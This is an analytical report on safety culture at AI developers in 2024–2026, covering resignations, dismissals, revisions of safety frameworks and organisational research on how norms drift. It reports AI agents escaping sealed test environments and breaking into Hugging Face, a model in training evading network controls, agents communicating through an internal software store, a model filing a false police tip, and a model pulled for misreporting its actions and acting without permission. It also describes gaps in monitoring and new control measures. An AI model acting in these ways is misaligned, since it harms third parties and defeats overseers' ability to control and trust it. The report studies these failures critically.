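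Baron and colleagues found that young Silicon Valley firms lost an average of 13% of their staff a year. At that rate, about three of the 30 would have left in eight months, rather than 14. The loss was probably well above ordinary turnover, even if Kokotajlo's count is somewhat off. But he relied on his own knowledge of the staff, and his count depends on whom he regarded as a safety researcher. Not everyone he named left in protest. John Schulman, a co-founder who went to Anthropic, said that lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving.

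Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October. He had led a team that worked on policies to help the company and society at large, and OpenAI closed that team too (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, resigned soon afterwards, partly because so many people who had shaped the company's culture had left, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. When objectors leave first, we would expect their departures to prompt more, as happened here.

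Some safety staff changed roles without leaving their company. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning. The company had set up the team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare project. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published in Obsolete, quotes a spokesperson as saying that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over all safety governance. According to the spokesperson, the committee's leaders would rotate every year to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Turnover figures would not show these changes, although the team had changed heads and then lost much of its separate role within two years.

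### Resignations from February to September 2026

At least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly resigned in one week of February 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He was also worried about crises unrelated to AI and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, where users had shared a great deal about themselves. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would not share users' conversations with advertisers.

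OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team at about the same time and described the change as routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned over an agreement with the US Department of Defense, citing "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

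These people objected to different things. Hitzig objected to advertisements, which a company could sell while still running every safety test carefully, so the resignation is poor evidence about whether companies finish safety testing before they launch. Sharma's letter is more relevant, but it doesn't identify a decision that the pressures had changed.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Soon afterwards, the chief executives of both companies endorsed slowing the pace of development.

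La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) sets Coxon's statement beside one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was still at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that people at the company sincerely believed this, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Coxon, who had left, and Hubinger therefore shared much the same fear. If such agreement is common, resignations might hardly change the average employee's view of the danger, though they could still reduce the number of employees willing to confront a manager about it.

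### Research and safety under one executive

In July Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's Safety Systems group, left the company. OpenAI merged the safety and research teams under a new vice-president, Mia Glaese, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, places the merger in a long series of safety exits and team closures. Achiam also left that month, after almost nine years. He had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a leading developer.

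The merger could strengthen a safety norm. Safety staff who work alongside researchers can object to a design while it is still easy to change, and the researchers may come to see them as colleagues. In laboratory groups, seeing a newcomer as a colleague made people more willing to adopt the newcomer's methods. But the merger also makes one person responsible for both research progress and safety, so a tester who thinks a project should stop has no separate head of safety to support her. NASA had a similar weakness before the *Columbia* accident, when its safety staff got their budgets from the programmes they checked.

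That summer, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. Glaese, an OpenAI executive, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, but Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

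Senior staff outside safety also left OpenAI in 2026. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that the company's head of ethics left in August and names nine other senior people who left or stepped back that year. Only two of the nine, Heidecke and Achiam, had led safety work. The others included the head of the video product Sora, two people with health problems, and the chief revenue officer, who left after eight months. A newspaper's list of well-known names is not a proper sample, but it suggests that part of the loss of safety leaders came from upheaval across the whole company.

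### Three dismissals in October

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After a news site published design details of OpenAI's newest model, the company's investigators suspected the three of leaking to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked to see their phones. Some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

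OpenAI says three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

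The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Each of the three tells a different story of the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He was the company's main technical contact with METR, so talking to it was his job.
- Balesni had shared a proposal that companies should avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read. He says he first removed the company's secrets and had permission to discuss it.
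- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman said that the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings. The effect on the remaining staff depends less on why the researchers were fired than on why staff believe they were fired. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang wrote that the message to those still there was clear. If Korbak and Wang are right, most of the effect on the norm will come from people who kept their jobs, and it would count as a change among stayers in the accounting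 formula.

Neither is a neutral judge of this, and frightened employees are more likely to contact them than unconcerned ones. OpenAI could test their claim by comparing how many concerns staff raised, and how often they contacted outside evaluators, in the months before and after the dismissals. A fall would not prove that staff were afraid, since they might have had fewer concerns, but an unchanged number would be evidence against Korbak's account.

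Enforcing a rule strengthens the expectation behind it. Here two expectations conflicted, because staff were supposed to protect the company's secrets and also help outsiders check its safety. When the boundary is unclear, a cautious employee will probably protect herself by saying less to the auditors. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules might preserve openness better than relying on the courage of whoever has the job.

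### Robinson's case against a way of working

David Robinson, who had also just resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

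"My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," wrote Robinson, the departing employee quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He blamed the rush from one launch to the next and OpenAI's "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, finding its faults and then fixing them. He thinks this method guarantees failures, and that they grow as models become more capable. Once a failure could be irreversible, he argues, developers have to get things nearly right the first time. He wants them to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

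If decent, able people take too little care because of their routines, replacing them with similar people will not help. NUMMI supports this argument to the extent that a workforce with a terrible record did well under a different system.

Other parts of the essay are about people, though. Robinson never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. He thinks that people who succeeded through extreme confidence do not naturally have the humility the work needs. And one of his two remedies is to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, which would presumably mean hiring some of those experts. (The other is new science to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.)

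The two arguments are compatible if the experts bring their routines with them. But at Oilco, employees worked around a routine borrowed from admired competitors, and in laboratory experiments, groups rarely adopted a method from someone they saw as an outsider, even when it was better. A nuclear plant engineer who joined an AI developer but had no power over launches could write excellent reports without delaying any launches.

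His praise for his colleagues is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he worked in the safety group, where people may have been more careful than those who set launch dates. If a few confident executives set the pace, who holds those posts could matter a great deal, even if everyone else is conscientious.

Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. His experience suggests that writing a framework and a dozen safety reports does not give someone enough influence to slow a company, though it doesn't rule out that someone else inside could have done so. The manager of Oilco's best site changed how his employees worked, but he had the power to reward and punish them.

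OpenAI replied that it was adding outside evaluators and closer monitoring, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The company did pause training more than once in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that it cannot slow down. But a company that worked by trial and error, as Robinson says OpenAI does, would also pause after an incident.

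### A veteran after three and a half years

Robinson said that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Growth alone can nearly explain this, even without mass departures. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and, according to press reports, about 4,500 in early 2026. Even if nobody had left in between, only about 17% of the later workforce would have been there in November 2023.

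The company's staff had roughly doubled every year. If 20% of employees also left each year, regardless of how long they had been there, only about 4% of employees would have worked there for at least three and a half years. About 60% would have joined within the past year.

Most of those recruits can't have seen many launches. Twelve launches in three and a half years is one every three and a half months, so even someone who joined a year ago would have been through only three or four. A leader of the Safety Advisory Group would see no more than that in a one-year term. On Hodgson's account of habit, three or four launches give people very little practice in holding a launch until the tests are finished, whereas recruits experience the pace of the work every day.

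Growth also dilutes the early staff's beliefs. In the simple calculation for a company that doubles in size each year, less than 2% of the gap between the founders' norm and the eventual one remains after three and a half years. OpenAI's early caution could therefore have faded without anybody changing their mind or resigning in protest. Early carelessness could fade just as quickly at a developer that grows this fast and recruits cautious people.

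Averages may understate the influence of the remaining veterans, because newcomers probably ask them for advice. For the same reason, losing Achiam after almost nine years or Robinson after three and a half could have done more damage than the number of departures suggests. The damage depends on whom they had trained, which outsiders don't know.

### Hiring into safety posts

OpenAI also brought in cautious people. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined its board a few weeks before Robinson's essay appeared. He has written that there is a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. As a board member, he has a share of formal authority over the company, which few safety researchers have.

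On 19 October, Madry announced his return to OpenAI. He had left in May to work on how AI could transform the economy, but now thought safety had to become a central priority, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to return and help him think about the pace of progress and what it meant for the company's strategy.

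Madry changed his priorities while he was away, because AI had entered what he called a different regime of progress. Neither selection nor socialisation fully explains this change. An analyst who treated dispositions as fixed would have classed him in May as someone who put usefulness first, and in October as a recruit for safety. If events can change people this much, they may also have changed employees who never left, so a rise in caution during 2026 need not be due to anything their employers did.

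A reputation for safety also helps developers recruit. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that argued for keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable, and later joined OpenAI. In its statement about their dismissal, OpenAI said it had championed their voices. People who join because of a promise are likely to check whether the company keeps it, like the recruits who took a neglected rule seriously at the government agency Tilcsik studied. Some may resign publicly if the company breaks its promise. A developer that never hired people worried about safety would have no resignations by safety researchers, so the number of protests is a poor way to compare companies.

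### Whether cautious people should join

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. After Leike resigned in 2024, some asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, should keep recommending jobs at OpenAI.

The main argument for joining is that someone will fill the post anyway. If a cautious person declines a job on the testing team, the company may hire someone who cares less about skipped tests. Insiders also learn about problems early and can object before a launch. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which few outsiders could have done.

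However, a safety researcher may make a company look more careful than it is, and her work may help it build more powerful models sooner. She may also have little effect. One more objector raises the share of objectors by about 0.02 percentage points among 4,500 staff, but by ten points in a testing team of ten. If the next applicant would have been just as cautious, her joining changes nothing. The decision to join should therefore depend heavily on the job, how much authority it carries, and who else would take it.

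Working outside AI developers is a viable alternative to working inside one. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in alarmed people across the industry, including Coxon, who resigned days later. METR could write it only because OpenAI gave it access and employees such as Korbak helped. Outside evaluators and cautious employees therefore partly depend on each other, which weakens the case for everyone making the same choice about where to work.

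The strongest evidence for joining as a group comes from Centola's experiment, in which a committed quarter of a group changed the whole group's convention. Worried people could much more easily make up a quarter of the staff who have a say in a launch than a quarter of the whole company. But they would have to keep objecting even when doing so threatened their jobs, and the October dismissals may have made that harder, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them.

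### Why leavers are a biased sample

People who leave and publish their reasons are unusual in several ways. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is careless. In a year, 60 of them leave, and ten of those 60 publish their reasons. Of the 700 who think the company is careful, 70 leave and one publishes. Ten of the 11 public statements are then critical, although most of the staff, and most of the leavers, disagree with them.

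If 600 employees thought the company was careless, and people left and published at the same rates, about 20 critical statements would appear, making up 97% of the total instead of 91%. Near-unanimity among people who publish is therefore almost useless as a measure of opinion inside the company. The number of critical statements is more informative, but it would also double if the company doubled in size and the split of opinion stayed the same.

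In the week Leike resigned, Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and would change its paperwork. Friendly farewells from before that week may therefore leave out some criticism.

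By 2026 the suspicion had reversed. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, responded to Robinson's essay by complaining that people discovered their consciences once they were rich, and one social media user wanted every such leaver to disclose how many shares they had owned and sold. Defenders answered that people without money can't afford to speak out, and that having money doesn't make someone's account false. Both sides may be right that people tend to speak out once they have money. If so, the public record over-represents long-serving staff with valuable shares and contains little from recruits who saw the same things but still needed the job.

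Better data would correct much of this. Monthly staffing figures for each team, including each person's length of service, would show whether safety staff leave faster than engineers who do similar work. Anonymous surveys could ask the same employees, on their first day and every six months after that, whether they would object to an early launch and whether they would expect to suffer for it. An outside body could interview everyone who left, including those who went quietly or were dismissed, and again a year later, when they would have less reason to be polite or angry.

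Even these data would mostly show what people think and why they leave. To find out whether a norm had changed, the researchers would also need the history of each launch, including who asked for a delay, what happened to the request, and whether that person was still at the company a year later.

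## Changes to safety procedures at AI developers, 2023–2026

Outsiders can compare the safety framework a company published in 2023 with the one it had in 2026, though they can't see the history of each launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and over the next four months OpenAI publicly rewrote many of its procedures.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were, with stricter protections at each higher level. Staff had to test for dangerous abilities each time the computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a level for which the company lacked adequate protections, the company would pause until it had them.

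Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, extended the interval between regular tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing better. It also admitted that staff had once finished a set of tests three days late. By reporting this breach, the company treated the old rule as still in force while relaxing it, so the case fits both sides of Geiger and Schröder's distinction between keeping a rule and rewriting it.

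Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It required new documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and dropped the pledge to pause. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The third version makes it harder for an employee to argue that training should stop. Under the first, she had to show that a protection was missing. Now she may also have to show that Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors, which senior managers can judge better than she can. The argument for the change is that one careful company achieves little by stopping while less careful ones continue. Even if that is right, the revision leaves more to managers' discretion, so the choice of managers matters more.

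Anthropic became more cautious in practice, at least for a time, in the same year that it weakened its written promise. That summer it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

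OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Staff rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas, and the company could not release a model that still rated high or critical after they added safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the second version, which reduced the levels to two. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so staff must have adequate safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. Staff must also write a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management makes the final decision, according to The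 Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The second version was looser in other ways. OpenAI moved mass persuasion risks from the framework to its other policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not rise. Shortly before, the press had reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

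Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows developers' safety policies, compared the two versions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found the second more sensibly organised and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave while the company's own staff are using them. But he thought it wasn't much of a commitment, because it mostly did not say how sure staff had to be that a safeguard worked.

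In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The document states that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so staff may have to keep track of two definitions.

Then, in August, OpenAI split its Preparedness team among other groups, according to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The framework remained in place after the team that first wrote it was broken up. The team's members may have stayed at the company, but they no longer worked together and could not prompt one another.

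The framework did affect development that month. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. The April 2025 rule required safeguards before development went further, and OpenAI kept many Astra projects on hold until they met a stricter standard. The framework may not fully explain this decision, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four weeks earlier, which gave the company another reason to be careful.

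### What nobody was watching in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out a task on their own, and sealed them off from the internet. Staff had also switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The agents managed to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

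Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It had reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, namely models that its staff used internally and its most advanced training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Yet OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The company already had a way to detect such an attack, but its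 routines did not apply it to this test.

More cautious staff would not necessarily have helped. Even a very careful person watching the monitors would have seen nothing, because the monitors did not cover the test. A cautious person planning the test might have asked who would be watching it. She would have thought of the question more easily if she had worked somewhere people always ask it, such as a nuclear plant.

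OpenAI's report lists two warning signs before the break-in. In May, agents used Artifactory, an internal store for software, in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised it and caused an outage. The break-in later that month began with another flaw in the same program. If staff knew that agents had done these things and kept testing, they were accepting a known danger, much as NASA learned to accept eroded O-rings. The comparison fails if they repaired the outage as an ordinary fault, unaware of the danger.

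Two researchers from METR and one from another non-profit investigated the breach. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They admit in their report that these agents have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Six days is also very little time to learn how people at a company of thousands usually work. METR found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2: The Intruder That Answers To No One* (2026). At one minute per message, an employee would need about 29 working weeks to read them. However much they cared about safety, staff could not have supervised those agents by reading their messages as they were sent.

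### What OpenAI changed

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped advanced models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided whether each project could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for succeeding.

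OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such training, and to all tests with tools, for its stronger models. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule requires the people who want to continue to resolve the doubt, whereas on the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers had to show that flying was unsafe. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so managers in a hurry will have an ongoing reason to reduce it.

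On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its new disclosure rules, published the same day, favour telling the public about an incident "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters.

Four days later a model in training got past the network controls and reached the internet. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's improvements since July had not been enough. This time the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

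On 28 September OpenAI took up safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers "should be required" to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the work the guidelines involve. Staff would check training data by hand as well as with agents, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and have someone on call to answer alarms. The guidelines do not cover models in use by staff or customers.

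According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Jasmine Wang co-led the safety-case programme. OpenAI dismissed her a few days after it published the guidelines. Her successors can read the guidelines but may lack her practice in questioning a weak safety case.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI described its protections at each stage from research to public release. Training environments would have no live connection to the internet. A new system called Control Room could, within 35 seconds of an order, stop a research project's models from producing further output, even if the project's own team had not built a stop button. Seven weeks earlier, safety cases had been only a recommendation to developers; OpenAI now said that it was using them throughout training and that they would slow its releases.

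### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted cyberattack tests with outside partners, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and reassigned about 150 engineers to alignment and security.

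The reassignment moved 150 existing employees to different teams without hiring anyone or writing new rules. In the accounting formula for a growing company, these employees are stayers, so any effect on the norm would appear in that group. However, they were newcomers to the teams that received them. If a team of 50 takes in 50 engineers from product work, half of the enlarged team is new.

The cardiologists Molitor studied adopted most of their new region's practice style within a year of moving, which suggests that the engineers could become more careful quite quickly. But each cardiologist joined colleagues who already worked in the local way. If the reassigned engineers outnumber the people they are meant to learn from, they may keep the habits of fast product work. Engineers who return to their old teams after three months could spread what they have learned to the rest of the company,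 or they could treat it as something needed only for an emergency that is over.

Reassigning staff is much faster than recruiting, and it uses people who already know the company's systems, but it can be reversed just as quickly. Hannan and Freeman would probably call it a peripheral change, since it doesn't change the company's mission or lines of authority.

### Whether the new procedures became routines

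By late November, OpenAI's new monitoring rules were about three months old and its safety-case guidelines about two, so staff had had little time to turn them into routines.

Staff get more practice with some procedures than with others. Monitoring runs every day, so the people on call could become used to the 30-minute rule within weeks. A safety case for a major training run comes up only a few times a year. Control Room depends little on habit because the system carries out the order, though somebody still has to be willing to give it.

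Frequent practice can also weaken the 30-minute rule. Suppose the system raises 100 of its most serious alarms in a month and two are real. An employee who dismisses them all will be right 98 times. After six months, she may dismiss an alarm because it looks like the others, without looking for conclusive proof that it is false. The shuttle engineers gradually loosened their limits in much the same way as flights returned safely. Tracking how often on-call staff pause runs and how often managers reverse those decisions would show whether this is happening.

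The best evidence that a new way of working had taken hold is OpenAI's decision in September to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because of concerns that researchers raised during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Saachi Jain, who led safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes pushed ahead without the user's permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If he is right, the decision is an example of a working routine. But customers would also have disliked the model, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that would sell well.

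OpenAI was also able to learn from its tests before the breach became public. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company says that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its usual tests had missed. The company paused staff access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. This is the sort of change from within that Feldman and Pentland describe.

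Other evidence points to slow or uneven practice. TechRadar reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that the company did not discover it until 72 days later. That was four weeks after the post announcing its improvements. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach. The TechRadar writer co-founded a security company and has products to sell, but he attributes the 72-day figure to Anthropic. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes another Anthropic model that could not load a practice form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government itself. Finding old incidents late is still better than not looking for them, and companies that begin to search their records will report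 long delays at first.

Growth may help the new procedures, because recruits who never worked under the old rules have no old habits to give up. If OpenAI went on doubling its staff each year while losing 20%, about 23% of its employees at the end of November had joined since the middle of August. But like the shuttle staff who joined NASA long after *Challenger*, these recruits cannot remember why the rules changed.

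Competition can discourage changes to safety procedures. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for all developers to share standards. Pausing is probably not yet a habit at OpenAI, since the company describes it as a sacrifice.

### California's lawsuit

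On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). He alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous but still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is asking the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

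OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major developer had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

No court has tested these claims. The case rests on public nuisance and misleading consumers, so a judge may be able to decide it from OpenAI's actions and public statements, without ruling on its culture.

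Pusateri's reply is relevant to whether developers should replace staff or revise routines. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents. If companies with different employees have similar accidents, the cause may be the methods, competition or technology they share. But developers recruit from one another, so they might also share a culture. Bonta said there were 80 known incidents, but this does not settle the question, because a company that searches more thoroughly and reports more will have a longer list.

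The lawsuit could produce better evidence than anything now public. Lawyers could ask for incident logs, messages about the May and July problems, and records of who requested monitoring and who refused it. Each side would quote the messages that helped its case, but researchers could read the rest if the court released them.

### The normalisation of deviance as a diagnosis

Bonta accuses OpenAI of acting knowingly. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that an organisation can drift into disaster without anyone knowingly taking an unacceptable risk. They extend Vaughan's account of *Challenger* to AI developers and identify four mechanisms:

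- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- Past success gives false assurance, because staff take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because work is divided among many teams.
- Independent oversight erodes as inspectors come to rely on the companies they inspect.

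*Challenger* illustrates the first two. Barkett and colleagues illustrate the third with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, and when a valve stuck open, confusing instruments misled them about what the reactor was doing. The fourth example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing gradually gave a piece of software more power over the aircraft's controls, and its engineers judged each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

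Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms operate at once at AI developers. Companies race one another, treat each uneventful launch as support for the next, separate safety researchers from the people who decide on launches, and write and enforce their own safety frameworks. Since drift can occur while everyone follows the rules, Barkett and colleagues don't expect more rules to be enough. They want safety staff to be able to stop a launch and to report outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. They also want managers to answer safety objections in writing. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams in July went against the first recommendation. Its 30-minute rule follows their advice to require evidence for continuing rather than for stopping.

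Barkett and colleagues say that their contribution is conceptual and that their three cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. They accept that resignations and revised policies are as consistent with companies learning as with companies drifting. They also concede that people in AI talk about these dangers far more than people at NASA or Boeing did, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

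They propose a way to tell learning from drift. A company's policy changes should follow new information about safety if it is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. The table applies this rough test to some of the changes above.

| Change | What it responded to | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is careless (April 2025) | Rivals' releases | Drift |
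| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Its lead over competitors | Drift |
| OpenAI widens its monitoring (August 2026) | The breach and Astra's test results | Learning |
| OpenAI adopts disclosure rules (September 2026) | The breach, and possibly legal pressure | Learning, or caution about the law |
| OpenAI halts training for 11 days (September 2026) | A second escape | Learning |

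Five hand-picked changes can't settle the question, and the two companies might dispute some of the labels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stressed that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Still, the rules became looser in periods without a famous accident and stricter after one. NASA also seems to have become more careful after *Challenger* and then relaxed. The changes of late 2026 therefore fit either view, and the revisions developers make after a quiet year will be more informative.

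### Work that models do

Models now do part of the work at AI developers. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led the work.

A growing share of a developer's conduct seems to depend on neither whom it hires nor its staff's habits, though this is an inference from the figures. If people lead only 74% of a company's work, raising the share of staff who would object to skipping a test from 40% to 60% raises the share of work led by such staff from about 30% to 44%. How the other 26% of the work is done depends on how the company trained the model and what it allows the model to access.

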